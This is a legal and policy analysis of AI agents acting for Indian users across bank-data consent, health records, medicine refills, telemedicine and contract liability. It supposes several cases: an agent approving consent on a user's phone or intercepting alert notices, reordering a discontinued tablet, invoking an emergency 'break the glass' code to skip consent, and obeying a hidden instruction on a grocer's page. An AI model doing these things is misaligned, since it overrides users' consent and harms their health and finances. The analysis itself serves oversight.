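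The account aggregator checks the request against these limits and should block it if it exceeds them. If the user approves, the user's bank checks the artefact, digitally signs the statements and sends them. The account aggregator passes them on without decrypting or storing them, as Legal Wires explains. Only the bank and the lender can read the statements, and the lender may use them only as the artefact allows.

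The user can revoke all or part of the consent, and the account aggregator then sends the bank a new consent artefact. This stops further transfers but does not retrieve statements the lender already has. Because the data for a one-time request is transferred within seconds, revoking consent after that has little effect.

The consent artefact has no field for identifying an agent. If software approved the request on the user's phone, the bank and the lender would think the customer had approved it. An agent that supplied its own notification address would also receive the notices meant to alert the user. RBI can add fields to the artefact, so it would not need a new law to require one that identifies an agent.

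A deployer cannot receive bank statements through an account aggregator unless a financial regulator supervises it. But the account aggregator may send the data to the customer, who can then give it to an agent. RBI's restriction on further use binds the account aggregator and the lender, not a deployer that gets the statements from its user. Until May 2027, this is the easiest way for an unregulated agent to obtain bank statements and the one with the fewest safeguards.

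### Can an agent consent for a person?

To send statements through Account Aggregator, the Pune agent must have approved four requests. The act does not specify whether an agent can give consent itself or can only carry out a decision the user has already made, so it is unclear whether those approvals were valid.

The argument for letting an agent consent starts with the wording of the act, which requires a "clear affirmative action" but does not require the person to press the consent button themselves. Telling an agent to find a loan and share the data lenders need is an affirmative action. The act also allows a person to consent through an intermediary, called a consent manager, which "shall act on her behalf". Because the act supplements other laws, it arguably leaves intact the general rule that people may act through others.

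The argument against letting an AI agent consent on a person's behalf is that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act specifies who can act for someone else. Parents act for children, guardians act for some people with disabilities, and a nominee can exercise a person's rights after death or incapacity. The act has no similar provision for a capable adult who wants to delegate consent for convenience. The substitutes it allows are also all people, and software has no legal personality.

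The consent manager provision gives less support than it first appears to for letting an agent consent on a user's behalf. The ministry's rules say a consent manager must "enable" the person to give consent, and in both of their examples the person approves the request. It would be odd for an unregistered agent to be able to decide for the user if a consent manager, which is a registered company with duties of loyalty, cannot.

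The first reading is hardest to reconcile with the notice requirement. Each lender must give the data principal its own notice. When the Pune user said "find me a cheaper loan", nobody had chosen the lenders yet, so the user could not have seen their notices. Consent given at that point was hardly specific or informed.

The second reading is therefore stronger, although it leaves an agent with useful work. If a user reads a bank's notice in the evening and tells the agent, "Send this bank six months of statements tomorrow," the user has made the decision and the agent only carries it out. An instruction to send six months of statements to any bank offering a rate below 11% is a harder case. It specifies the data, the purpose and the kind of recipient, but the user has not seen the notice from the bank that receives the statements.

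The lender has the strongest reason to care who approves a request, because it has to prove consent. If it knows that agents are approving requests, its safest course is to require confirmation directly from the user. Sahamati's rules also support direct confirmation, since they prohibit "auto-approval or default acceptance" on consent screens (in Srikanta (2026), in *Fair Use Explained*). That rule was presumably written about pre-ticked boxes, but software that presses "accept" every time has the same effect.

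### "Manage my money"

Some instructions are open-ended. A user who tells an agent to "manage my money" may want a spending chart, investment advice, a cheaper loan or all three. A purpose this broad would probably not count as specific under the act.

The Account Aggregator rules already divide consent by purpose. Srikanta sets out the principle of "one consent, one purpose", with separate limits for two services that an ordinary user might regard as the same.

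| | Spending insights | Wealth management advice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of consent | 1 year | 1 year |
| Maximum data fetches a month | 45 | 31 |
| Investment history | 10 years | 20 years |
| Most other financial history | 13 months | 13 months |

A loan would need a third consent. None of the three would let the agent move money, because the RBI does not allow account aggregators to support transactions, so the agent needs separate authority to pay. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly distinguish between an agent's rights to access data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions.

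Even under the narrower consents, one approval for spending insights permits 45 fetches a month, or 540 a year. Sahamati recommends that companies stop collecting data about inactive users and fetch it when the user asks or there is a need. An agent makes that test harder to apply, because it can request fresh data every morning for a user who has not opened the app in months.

The limits also reflect what companies said they needed. For wealth management, the monthly figure came partly from a poll of industry council members. A household that wants a monthly budget could manage with one fetch a month, and Sahamati tells companies they needn't use the maximum.

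### Second tasks and second agents

An agent with access to a year of bank statements can identify where its user shops. Using that information for the next grocery order would be natural for the Pune agent, but it would be a new purpose that needs its own consent or another legal basis under the act. A regulated company that obtained the statements through Account Aggregator is also not allowed to reuse spending data to sell the customer a loan, even if it has a broad privacy policy.

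These rules suit databases better than agents with memory. A company can label a file "loan assessment" and restrict who opens it. An agent may remember that the user buys diabetic food without recording that the fact came from a bank statement. To comply, the deployer would have to keep each task's memory separate or label every remembered fact with its permitted purpose.

When an agent passes data to another company's agent, that company's legal role depends on how it uses the data. Suppose the Pune agent uses a specialist loan-comparison agent run by a second company. If that company works only on the deployer's instructions, it is a processor and the deployer is responsible for what it does with the data. If it also uses the statements to build its own credit scores, it is a fiduciary and needs its own legal basis.

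The act's requirement for a contract could be a serious obstacle when agents find and hire each other automatically, because they may belong to companies that have never dealt with one another. A deployer whose agent sent personal data to such a processor without a valid contract would break the act, even if the second agent did its job perfectly. From May 2027, users can also ask a fiduciary to name every other fiduciary and processor that received their data, so deployers will need a record of each transfer.

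### Consent fatigue and standing rules

These protections take up the user's attention. To compare four lenders properly, a user must read four notices and approve four consent artefacts. The requirement to give notice every time could add to what Conventus Law calls a "tsunami of notices".

Vaidyanathan, Srinivasa and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership and Flow Primitives for Scalable Consent Management in Digital Public Infrastructures*, argue that people who receive too many requests stop thinking about what their choices mean. This is plausible, but they assume it as a premise of their technical design and did not test it on users. Sahamati requires consent screens to show the key terms and clearly labelled buttons to accept or reject, but meeting this requirement is not evidence that people understand the terms. A better test of understanding would be to ask users, a day after they consent,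 which data they shared, with whom and for how long.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose policy-based consent, in which the user sets rules in advance and software applies them to each request. Each rule specifies an event, a condition, and an action that is required, permitted or forbidden. The Pune user might permit the software to share six months of statements when a bank asks for them, if the user has already shortlisted that bank. A second rule could forbid the bank from passing the statements on.

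In this design, data sit in digital lockers. A lender can receive a link to the statements, with a set expiry date, instead of its own copy. This would make revocation much more useful than under Account Aggregator, because closing the link ends access. Closing the link would not delete information an AI model had already received, and an agent could still pass that information to another agent after the link expired.

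Standing rules also make the act's notice requirement hard to meet, because the user writes the rule before a particular lender sends its notice. Regulators could reduce the problem by having all lenders of one kind use the same notice. A user who had read it once would then know most of what the next lender's notice would say, though each lender would still have to send it.

Refusing a request is much simpler than consenting to one, because the act's demanding test applies only to consent. An agent could therefore reject unsuitable requests under standing rules without anyone having to decide whether software can consent. In the Pune case, it could turn away any lender that wanted statements before quoting a rate, then show the user the original notices from the one or two lenders worth considering and leave the approval to the user.

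## Giving an agent access to health records and care

When the Pune agent refills the parent's medicines, the user gives the instruction but the records are about the parent, and a mistake could make the parent ill. The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission (ABDM) has its own consent procedure for sharing health records. Separate rules determine who may give medical advice, prescribe and dispense. Few of these rules provide for software that acts for a patient.

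### How a record moves

Each medical record stays with the hospital, clinic or laboratory that created it. ABDM centrally holds only the data it needs to identify patients, professionals and facilities. The basic rules are in the *Health Data Management Policy*, which dates from when ABDM was called the National Digital Health Mission.

A patient joins by opening an Ayushman Bharat Health Account (ABHA), which has a number and an address that looks like an email address. Joining is voluntary, and no hospital may refuse treatment just because a patient has no account.

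Suppose the parent sees a new doctor whose clinic wants the parent's earlier prescriptions:

1. The hospital that holds the prescriptions has already linked them to the parent's health account.
2. The clinic sends a consent request to the parent's ABHA address.
3. The parent reads the request in an app and approves, changes or refuses it.
4. ABDM's consent manager signs a consent artefact and notifies the hospital.
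5. The clinic uses the artefact to request the records. The hospital checks that the consent is still valid and sends them.

The consent manager handles the permission without seeing the records, so the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's *Health Information Exchange Consent Manager (HIE-CM)* calls it a "data blind gateway". This consent manager is part of the mission, whereas a consent manager under the data protection act is a separate company that must register with the Data Protection Board.

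*Understanding Consents*, a guide for software developers, lists the fields of a request.

| Field | In the clinic's request |
|---|---|
| Patient | The parent's ABHA address |
| Purpose | Care management |
| Organisation | The clinic |
| Requester | The doctor's name and registration number |
| Types of record | Prescriptions and outpatient consultation notes |
| Dates of the records | The past two years |
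| Access | Viewing, with a stated frequency |
| Erasure date | When the clinic must delete its copy |

If the parent withdraws consent, the clinic must delete its copy at once, whereas under Account Aggregator withdrawing consent only stops further transfers. ABDM also requires developers to test that records disappear from the clinic's view once consent expires, according to *Storing Consent Artefacts*. That test can't show whether someone has already copied the records elsewhere.

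The guide lists six permitted purposes: care management, emergencies, public health, healthcare payments, research on a disease, and a patient's request for their own records. An agent requesting health records to find a cheaper loan could not honestly choose any of them.

By 12 August 2026 ABDM had 964 million health accounts and over 1.1 billion linked records, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Affordable and Accessible Healthcare for All* (2026). That is only about 1.1 records per account, so an agent that reads a patient's linked records will often see a small part of their medical history. One reason is that in July only 272,000 of the 533,000 registered facilities had adopted software that works with ABDM, according to The Pioneer's *Ayushman Bharat Digital mission now one of world’s largest health ecosystems*. The government is pressing for near-universal adoption of health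 accounts, as Hindustan Times' *Centre push for wider adoption of ABHA accounts* (2026) reported in September, but new accounts won't give agents fuller medical histories unless hospitals also link their records.

### Fetching the prescription

The Pune agent's deployer could apply to join ABDM as an organisation that requests records. Under the health data policy, it would have to collect only the data it needs and assess the risks before using new technology on patients' data. It would also need the parent's consent before disclosing the records to anyone else.

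The parent has to approve the request, even though their son or daughter is the one using the agent. The policy asks patients joining ABDM to name a nominee, who must be an adult human. The nominee can consent for the patient only if the patient is seriously ill, incapacitated or in danger and cannot consent. The policy has no similar arrangement for a healthy parent who would prefer a son or daughter to deal with the app.

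An easier route is for the parent to request their own records and forward them to the user's agent. The code for such requests applies only when the patient makes the request personally, but the hospital probably could not tell if software on the parent's phone made it instead. Once the records reach a deployer outside ABDM, the duties the policy places on requesters no longer protect them.

The agent then finds a record that wrongly lists as current a tablet the doctor stopped last month. The hospital must take the necessary steps to keep its data accurate and up to date, so it is responsible for the error. If the parent gets the record corrected and the correction affects the parent's interests, the hospital must also notify those who received the old version, but the agent may already have ordered the medicine by then.

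The hospital's records could also be accurate. A prescription from June shows what the doctor ordered then, and the decision to stop the tablet may be in the notes of a later consultation. An agent that asked only for prescriptions would miss those notes. Collecting as little data as possible protects the parent's privacy, but here it makes the refill less safe. The deployer designed the request, so it would be more at fault than the hospital.

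### Ordering the refill

The Drugs Rules 1945 let a pharmacy sell prescription medicines only with a doctor's prescription and under a registered pharmacist's supervision. The pharmacy may dispense a prescription only once unless the doctor has written on it that it can be repeated.

This old rule would stop some of the agent's mistakes. If the parent's prescription did not allow repeats, the pharmacy should have refused the order, and the pharmacist is accountable for having dispensed it. But if the doctor had allowed six monthly refills and then stopped the tablet after two, the pharmacist would see a valid prescription and have no obvious reason to refuse.

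In that case, the doctor is responsible for telling the parent and recording the change. The deployer let the agent reorder the tablet without asking the parent, who probably knew the doctor had stopped it. None of these health rules covers that design choice, so the deployer's responsibility would depend on consumer and negligence law.

Online sales add some uncertainty because the health ministry published draft rules for online pharmacies in 2018 but had not finalised them by 2025. An online pharmacy that accepts an agent's order therefore relies largely on rules for sales in physical shops.

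It would be safer for the parent to get a new prescription, which a doctor can often issue remotely. The *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020), issued by the Board of Governors in supersession of the Medical Council of India, which then regulated doctors, allow a doctor who has seen the parent in person within the past six months to renew medicines for a long-term condition such as diabetes by video, phone or text. The doctor may send the prescription straight to a pharmacy only with the patient's explicit consent, and the patient chooses the pharmacy. An agent with a preferred pharmacy should therefore ask the parent before using it.

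A doctor who renews the wrong medicine remotely is as professionally accountable as one who does so in person. For the parent, the main advantage over letting the agent reuse an old prescription is that a qualified, accountable person has to decide whether the medicine is still suitable.

### Booking a consultation

The government's health app, Aarogya Setu 2.0, lets people book hospital appointments and remote consultations, according to IANS's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission links over 104 crore health records* (2026). An agent that can operate the parent's phone could presumably book these too.

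If the agent chose an appointment by price alone, it might book a doctor who could not renew the prescription. A remote appointment with a new doctor counts as a first consultation. If it takes place by phone or text, the doctor can prescribe only common medicines, such as paracetamol, and any that the government has approved for emergencies. To renew blood pressure tablets, the agent should book the parent's usual doctor or at least a video call.

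The doctor must confirm the patient's identity. The guidelines treat a patient who starts a consultation as having consented, but require explicit consent if a caregiver starts it. A caregiver may be a relative or "any person authorized by the patient". If the patient is an adult who can take part but is absent, the caregiver needs formal authorisation, a verified document proving the relationship, or the patient's confirmation at an earlier in-person visit. Software is unlikely to count as a person here, so the agent can arrange the appointment but the parent or the user must attend.

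The agent might also fill in the form that describes the parent's symptoms. Under the guidelines, patients are responsible for the accuracy of what they tell the doctor, which makes sense when they write their own answers. If the agent leaves out an allergy, the parent could be blamed for a form they never saw. The doctor must still gather enough information to make a proper judgement, so a careful doctor would read the form back to the parent before prescribing.

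The danger is greater when a symptom is urgent. If the parent mentions chest pain and the agent books a routine appointment for Thursday, no doctor will see the complaint until then. The doctor's duty to recommend immediate in-person care begins only at the consultation. The deployer therefore has to make the agent recognise possible emergencies and tell the user to get help immediately.

### What software may tell a patient

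The Board of Governors, which the National Medical Commission has since replaced, did not allow platforms based on AI to "counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines". AI may help a doctor evaluate or diagnose a patient, but the doctor must give the final advice or prescription directly. The guidelines are an appendix to the professional conduct regulations for doctors.

Counselling in the guidelines broadly includes food restrictions, home physiotherapy, and dos and don'ts for a patient on cancer drugs. An agent that advises the parent to avoid grapefruit with a certain tablet would be counselling, but one that only displays the doctor's written instructions probably would not be.

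It is less clear which software the ban covers. The wording is general, but it appears in a chapter on platforms that connect patients with a network of doctors. Read narrowly, the ban would not cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which has no doctors to offer. The penalty supports this reading. The regulator can blacklist a platform so that doctors may no longer use it, which would barely affect an assistant that works without them. But the sentence reserving counselling and prescribing for doctors is not limited to such platforms, and it would be strange if a company could avoid the ban by removing the doctors from its service. The regulator could settle the matter by amending the guidelines, with the central government's approval.

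The permitted use is already widespread. The Press Information Bureau reports that AI tools supported doctors in 282 million consultations on eSanjeevani, the government's telemedicine service, between April 2023 and November 2025. In these consultations the doctor sees the software's suggestion and can reject it, but no doctor checks advice from the parent's own agent before the parent sees it.

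Medical software must also comply with product regulation. Since February 2020, the legal definition of a "drug" has included medical devices and their software, as Conventus Law explains. The Medical Devices Rules 2017 therefore apply, and the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), the national drug regulator, helps enforce them. CDSCO's final guidance on medical software, released on 21 July 2026, covers AI-enabled software and monitoring after sale, according to the National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026).

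The rules place devices in four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the class of standalone software depends partly on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is to the medical decision. An agent that reads the parent's blood sugar results and recommends a new insulin dose would raise more concern than one that sends a reminder.

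Whether software is a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Software that a company offers for diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device, which gives the company a manufacturer's duties. A company that offers a general household assistant can argue that it didn't intend any medical use, even if thousands of users ask about their medicines. That argument would be weaker if the company advertised medicine refills or dosage advice. The CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) doesn't settle such a case, because its opening notice says it is for public awareness and refers readers to the act and the rules for professional purposes.

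### The 2026 health AI strategy

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) sets out the government's approach. The chief executive of the National Health Authority (NHA), which runs ABDM, chaired the committee that wrote it. The strategy is guidance and creates no new legal duties.

It applies the seven principles of the national AI guidelines to health. People must always stay in control, and accountability for what AI does lies with people "based on the function they perform". For the Pune refill, this would mean looking separately at the hospital's record, the doctor's instructions, the pharmacist's check and the deployer's design.

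The committee recommends stricter oversight for riskier systems. Software that helps doctors make clinical decisions could face stringent checks, while administrative tools could face very few. The Pune agent is hard to classify because ordering a repeat prescription looks administrative, but the agent could order the wrong medicine. The committee's criteria include a system's autonomy and its effect on patients, which would justify treating unattended refills as high risk. An agent that only books appointments could be rated lower risk if it handled emergencies safely.

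The strategy would divide liability among the developer, the deployer, the service provider and the user case by case, depending on who caused the harm. Compliance with safety standards would be the basis for deciding, but part of that basis is still missing, because the strategy also recommends developing measures of safety and bias for AI in healthcare. The strategy describes India's existing arrangements for health AI as partly fragmented and calls for formal coordination between health, technology and legal authorities.

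### Why rupee limits are not enough

A month's supply of a common blood pressure tablet can cost less than a bottle of cooking oil, so no spending limit on UPI would stop an agent from buying the wrong tablet. Refunding the price would not help a parent who became ill from it.

Limits on refills should instead depend on the treatment. The user and the parent could let the agent reorder only listed medicines, at the same dose, up to a set quantity and end date. A prescription already contains most of these terms, so a machine-readable version could authorise refills roughly as a mandate authorises payments. It would still need a reliable way for the doctor to cancel a medicine and for the pharmacy to learn of the cancellation before the next refill.

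As with the bank statements, nobody can undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to an employer or relative. ABDM's duty to delete records after a patient withdraws consent helps only if the agent has not already shared the information.

If the parent cannot consent in an emergency and has no available nominee, the health data policy lets any adult family member with proof of the relationship consent on the parent's behalf. ABDM also has a "break the glass" code for urgent care, which is reserved for extreme circumstances according to the guide to consent requests. An agent that could use this code whenever it suspected an emergency could bypass ordinary consent.

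The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI) suggests a narrower solution, in which software could automatically approve access to information such as blood group and allergies in an emergency. This is one of the better cases for automatic consent, because the doctor needs the information quickly and the system would not have to release the patient's whole history. Someone other than the agent should still confirm that there is an emergency.

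The age limits also differ. A caregiver may consult a doctor on behalf of a patient aged 16 or under without separate authorisation, but the health data policy requires a parent's or guardian's consent for anyone under 18. An agent acting for a 17-year-old could therefore need a parent's consent to fetch the records and the teenager's own consent for the consultation.

### Policy and practice

The main rules on ABDM records are in a policy, which the government can revise without going to Parliament. A second draft, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission's *Health Data Management Policy* (2022), appeared in April of that year. Anyone who breaks the policy can lose access to ABDM, and a hospital can lose the ID it needs to take part. The policy leaves liability for a data breach to other laws. Expelling a large hospital would make records harder for patients to get, so the NHA has reason to use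 that sanction sparingly.

ABDM has a working consent procedure, and patients can view their consents through their health accounts. Policy Circle therefore goes too far when it argues that India built a good consent system for financial data and never extended it to health. But the health and financial systems are separate, so the Pune user's family would have to check ABDM for health records and an account aggregator for bank statements.

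Some official forms also ask for broad consent. A Ministry of Health and Family Welfare form for the national hepatitis programme combines consent to use the patient's health account with consent to link past government health records. A model form from the National Digital Health Mission lets a provider use whatever personal data "may be necessary" for the patient's care. Both forms are convenient for a busy clinic, but they fit poorly with the policy's requirement that consent be given for a particular purpose. If an agent filled in such a form, the parent might not notice how much it covered.

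Patients approve ABDM consent requests on their phones, so a wrong number could send a request to a stranger, or to an agent on a relative's phone. Another NHA programme has had problems with its phone records. In 2023 India's Comptroller and Auditor General found nearly 750,000 people registered under one mobile number in the database of the government's health insurance scheme. The health ministry replied that the scheme identifies patients through Aadhaar and uses phone numbers only to contact them. The audit did not cover ABDM's consent system.

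## Deciding whose act it is in law when an agent acts

Suppose the Pune user asks the agent for 4 kg of rice and it orders 40 kg. At ₹45 a kilo, the bill is ₹1,800 instead of ₹180. That is below the user's ₹2,000 weekly limit, so the payment goes through. The grocer delivered the 40 kg ordered and refuses to take any back. The user wants someone to refund the extra ₹1,620.

A court would have to decide attribution, meaning whether the order counts as the user's, so that the user owes the grocer for 40 kg. It would also have to decide whether somebody else, most likely the deployer, must compensate the user. The user can be entitled to compensation even if they have to pay the grocer.

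Parliament wrote none of the relevant statutes with AI agents in mind, and Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for them. An Indian court would therefore work through older law. (Whether the bank must refund the payment is a separate matter under RBI's customer liability rules.)

### The Information Technology Act

Under section 10A of *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a contract is not unenforceable "solely on the ground that such electronic form or means was used", so the rice order cannot be challenged on that ground alone. A contract still requires an offer and an acceptance, each legally attributable to a person.

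Section 11 attributes an electronic record to its "originator" if the originator sent it, if a person with the originator's authority sent it, or if it came from an information system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator to operate automatically". An originator is a person who sends a message or causes someone or something to send it. The user caused this order by asking for rice. The deployer arguably caused it too, but the definition excludes intermediaries, which include anyone who provides a service with respect to another person's record. Even if a deployer fails the stricter conditions for an intermediary's immunity, it could claim to be an intermediary for this purpose, which would leave the user as the originator.

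The wording about programmed systems fits a standing order better than it fits the Pune agent. The developer trained the model and the deployer configured it for all its customers, probably before this user signed up. It is hard to argue that they did so on behalf of the user, who contributed only one sentence. "Programmed" also suggests that somebody fixed the steps in advance, but the agent chose the shop and filled in the quantity itself.

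India took the wording of Section 11 from a 1996 United Nations model law and still uses it, although the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) has since written a newer Model Law on Automated Contracting. In its guide to the new law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the earlier texts assumed systems were programmed or operated by or for one of the parties. People now also use systems that third parties run, and have little control over the programming. The new model law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this.

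An Indian court could reach the same result without new wording. It could decide that typing an instruction in ordinary language now counts as programming, or that the agent is a tool like a phone and the user therefore sent the order personally. One of these arguments would probably succeed, because otherwise the order would legally be nobody's act, and a grocer who had done nothing wrong would have no contract to enforce.

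Indian courts have given little guidance. Indian Kanoon, a legal database, lists only 35 documents that cite section 11, and its page on section 10A lists 16. The closest Indian decision concerns a seller's mistake. In 2014 a law student ordered a laptop on Amazon's Indian site for ₹190 instead of ₹23,499 and received an email confirmation. Amazon cancelled the order hours later because of "pricing issues", according to LiveLaw. Odisha's state consumer commission sided with the student and awarded him ₹45,000, including ₹10,000 in punitive damages (Bar and Bench, *Odisha Consumer Commission directs Amazon to pay Rs. 45,000*).

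If a website's pricing error binds the seller, the same logic could bind a buyer whose software adds a zero. But the commission was protecting a consumer from a large company, so its decision is weak authority for making a consumer pay.

Indian writers also rely on an American ruling. On 4 August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the agent is only a tool. Patel's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* (2026) treats this as a crucial principle for deciding who is behind an agent's acts.

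The ruling is of limited use for the rice order because the court was interpreting anti-hacking laws at a preliminary stage and did not decide who pays for a wrong purchase. Perplexity's browser also runs on the user's own machine, and an agent that runs on the deployer's servers would be harder to describe as the user's tool.

### Agency under the Contract Act

The Indian Contract Act 1872 defines an agent as a "person" employed to act for another, the principal. Software cannot qualify because it is not a person. Legal60's *Agentic AI Practical Approaches to Liability under Indian Law*, written by the law firm Poovayya & Co, argues instead that software cannot qualify because agents must be adults of sound mind, which overstates the age rule. Under section 184, a child can make a contract that binds the principal, but is not answerable to the principal for mistakes.

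The comparison with a child is still useful because it shows that Indian law already allows an agent to commit someone else's money without being answerable for it. A court can also draw on the act's other rules on agents by analogy, though they support different conclusions here.

Sections 227 and 228 apply when an agent exceeds its authority. If the authorised part of a deal can be separated from the rest, only that part binds the principal; otherwise, the principal may refuse the whole deal. In the act's example, an agent told to buy 500 sheep buys 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single price, and the principal may refuse them all. If the grocer sent forty individually priced 1 kg bags, the user could offer to keep four of them, but if it sent one 40 kg sack, the user could refuse it.

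Section 237 favours the grocer because it binds a principal whose words or conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. In the act's example, an owner gives an agent goods to sell and privately sets a minimum price. A buyer unaware of this limit agrees a lower price with the agent, and the owner must honour it.

The rice order is closer to this second example. The user gave the agent a shop account, a delivery address and a way to pay, and the grocer never saw the instruction to buy 4 kg. Unlike an order for 4,000 kg, an order for 40 kg would not look like an error, because some Indian households buy rice in large sacks. The user therefore probably has to pay the grocer.

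The user can also weaken their position by accepting the purchase afterwards. Patel notes that a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by conduct as well as in words. A user who knows about the mistake and starts cooking the rice may have accepted the whole order, so it is safer to complain promptly and leave the rice unopened.

A human agent who ignores instructions must compensate the principal. Patel cites the Supreme Court's 1951 decision in *Pannalal Jankidas v. Mohanlal* for this rule. Software has no money to pay compensation, but the deployer is a company, which can be an agent. The user could argue that they engaged the deployer to buy groceries and that the software is only the deployer's tool for doing so. The deployer would then owe the user an agent's duty to follow instructions.

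This argument would be fairly strong against a company that advertises "we do your shopping" and charges for it, but weaker against one that sells a program for users to run as they like. Either company will probably deny in its terms that it is anyone's agent.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the user must show that the deployer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an actual loss. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, 2026) sets out these elements and explains why AI makes the third hard to prove.

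The breach would be the easiest part to prove, because the deployer could have compared the order with the user's instruction or past orders. If the household normally buys 4 kg, a simple check would catch an order for 40 kg.

The deployer might reply that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. Two lawyers at S&R Associates, writing for Chambers, warn of a "responsibility gap" because an agent's actions may not be foreseeable and there may be no single company with enough control to be fully responsible.

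Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the *kind* of harm, even if it could not foresee exactly how the harm would happen. The deployer need only have foreseen that its agent would sometimes order the wrong amount, not that it would order 40 kg of rice. This is the better argument, but it rests mostly on Australian and English judgments, which Indian courts may follow but are not bound by.

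The Canadian decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Patel cites, helps the user on a narrower point. The airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about claiming a bereavement fare, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The deployer of an agent would also be unlikely to succeed by blaming its own software. But the chatbot was the airline's, not the passenger's, so the case does not settle whether users must pay for what their own agents order.

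Two obstacles remain. Courts are generally more cautious about awarding damages in negligence for a purely financial loss than for an injury. The deployer also holds the evidence, and Menon and colleagues point out that the Consumer Protection Act does not require AI companies to keep detailed operating records.

The Supreme Court has eased a similar burden for patients. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), it required the hospital to prove that it had taken due care, and the claimant did not have to show which member of staff was at fault. A user could argue that a deployer should bear the same burden, because only the deployer can find out what went wrong inside its system. But a court might not extend a rule about medical harm to a grocery order.

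### Consumer law

The Consumer Protection Act 2019 offers two kinds of claim, one for defective products and one for deficient services. A product claim does not suit the rice order, even though it can make a manufacturer liable without negligence.

It is unclear whether an AI agent is a "product". Menon and colleagues quote a definition that covers articles, goods and substances in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state". In the *Tata Consultancy Services* case, the Supreme Court treated software as goods, but it was interpreting a state sales tax law. The term "defect" is also hard to apply, since it means falling short of a standard set by law or by a contract. No Indian law specifies how accurately an agent must read a quantity, so the user would need a contractual promise from the company.

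Even a user who got past both problems would fail, because the act's definition of "harm" for product liability excludes purely economic loss, and the user has lost only money. The claim would be worth much more if the agent had ordered the wrong tablet and the parent had become ill.

The claim for deficient service fits better. It covers faults and shortcomings in how a company performs a service, including negligence, and the user can recover a financial loss. If the deployer undertook to buy what the user asked for, ordering ten times as much is a clear shortcoming. But the act does not cover free services, so a user who pays a subscription for the agent has a stronger claim than one who pays nothing.

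The user might not have to work out which company was at fault. Menon and colleagues cite a case involving Bajaj Auto in which the manufacturer, dealer, showroom and service centre were jointly and severally liable, so the customer could seek the full amount from any of them. But they also find that in most cases complainants must show how each company caused the harm, which is difficult when one company supplies the model and another the agent.

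### Terms that put the loss on the user

The deployer's terms will probably make the user responsible for every order and limit the deployer's liability to the fees the user has paid. The grocer's terms may include a clause requiring the account holder to pay for anything ordered through the account. That clause could settle attribution before a court considers section 11. UNCITRAL's new model law likewise gives priority to what the parties have agreed on attribution.

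Such terms are already common between businesses. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) describes standard technology agreements that leave a business customer with no clear way to recover the cost of claims over an agent's mistakes, such as incorrect orders to suppliers. Indian consumers, whom the paper does not discuss, have more protection than a company that negotiates its own contracts.

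Under the Consumer Protection Act, a contract is unfair if its terms significantly change the consumer's rights, for example by imposing an unreasonable condition that puts the consumer at a disadvantage. State and national consumer commissions can declare such terms void, but district commissions, where small claims normally start, cannot. The Pune user would therefore have to go to the state commission to challenge a clause in a dispute over ₹1,620.

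These clauses have not been tested before a commission. A clause that makes users pay for what they actually asked for seems reasonable, but making them pay for the deployer's errors is harder to defend because they cannot inspect or test the software. A liability cap equal to one month's fee might be too low if the fee is ₹99 and a single mistake costs many times that.

### Changing one fact at a time

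| What happened | Does the user owe the grocer for 40 kg? | The user's best argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread "4 kg" | Probably | The deployer's service was deficient | The deployer's terms and control of the evidence |
| The grocer's page contained a hidden instruction to buy 40 kg | Probably not | The grocer obtained the order by fraud | Proving who hid the text |
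| A model update made the agent misread quantities | Probably | The deployer should have tested the update | The deployer will blame the developer |
| The user asked the agent to "stock up on rice" | Almost certainly | The deployer should have made the agent ask | The instruction allowed a large order |

The Contract Act lets a party cancel a contract that the other side obtained by fraud. If the grocer hid an instruction on its page to deceive the user's agent, a court would probably find that deceiving the tool a person relies on is a way of deceiving that person. The grocer could object that it deceived only software, since the user never read the page, but this would probably fail for the same reason.

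UNCITRAL's model law has an optional rule that avoids the problem. Under it, the grocer could not rely on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the grocer knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A grocer who planted the instruction would meet the second condition.

If an outsider hid the instruction in a product review, an honest grocer would not know about it, so the user would probably have to pay the grocer and then claim against the deployer for failing to guard against a well-known kind of attack.

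If a faulty update causes the error, the user's position towards the grocer does not change, because the grocer still received an ordinary order. The claim against the deployer becomes easier to prove. If the agent read quantities correctly on Monday and added a zero for thousands of users on Tuesday, that pattern is evidence against the deployer. At ₹1,620 each, 100,000 affected users would lose ₹16.2 crore, which makes legal action much more realistic than it is for one household.

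The user has no contract with the developer, and product liability is again unhelpful for this financial loss. The deployer can claim from the developer only as far as the contract between them allows. It may have to compensate its users for a fault it did not create, although it chose to install the update without adequate tests.

If the user made only a vague request to "stock up on rice", the agent did not exceed its authority. Legal60 gives a similar example of an agent that decides none of a company's advertising campaigns work and cancels them all. The cancellation is unexpected but arguably within the discretion the company gave the agent.

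Some academics think such an order might not form a contract at all. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm fall short of "the level of objectively manifested intent necessary to ground a contractual promise".

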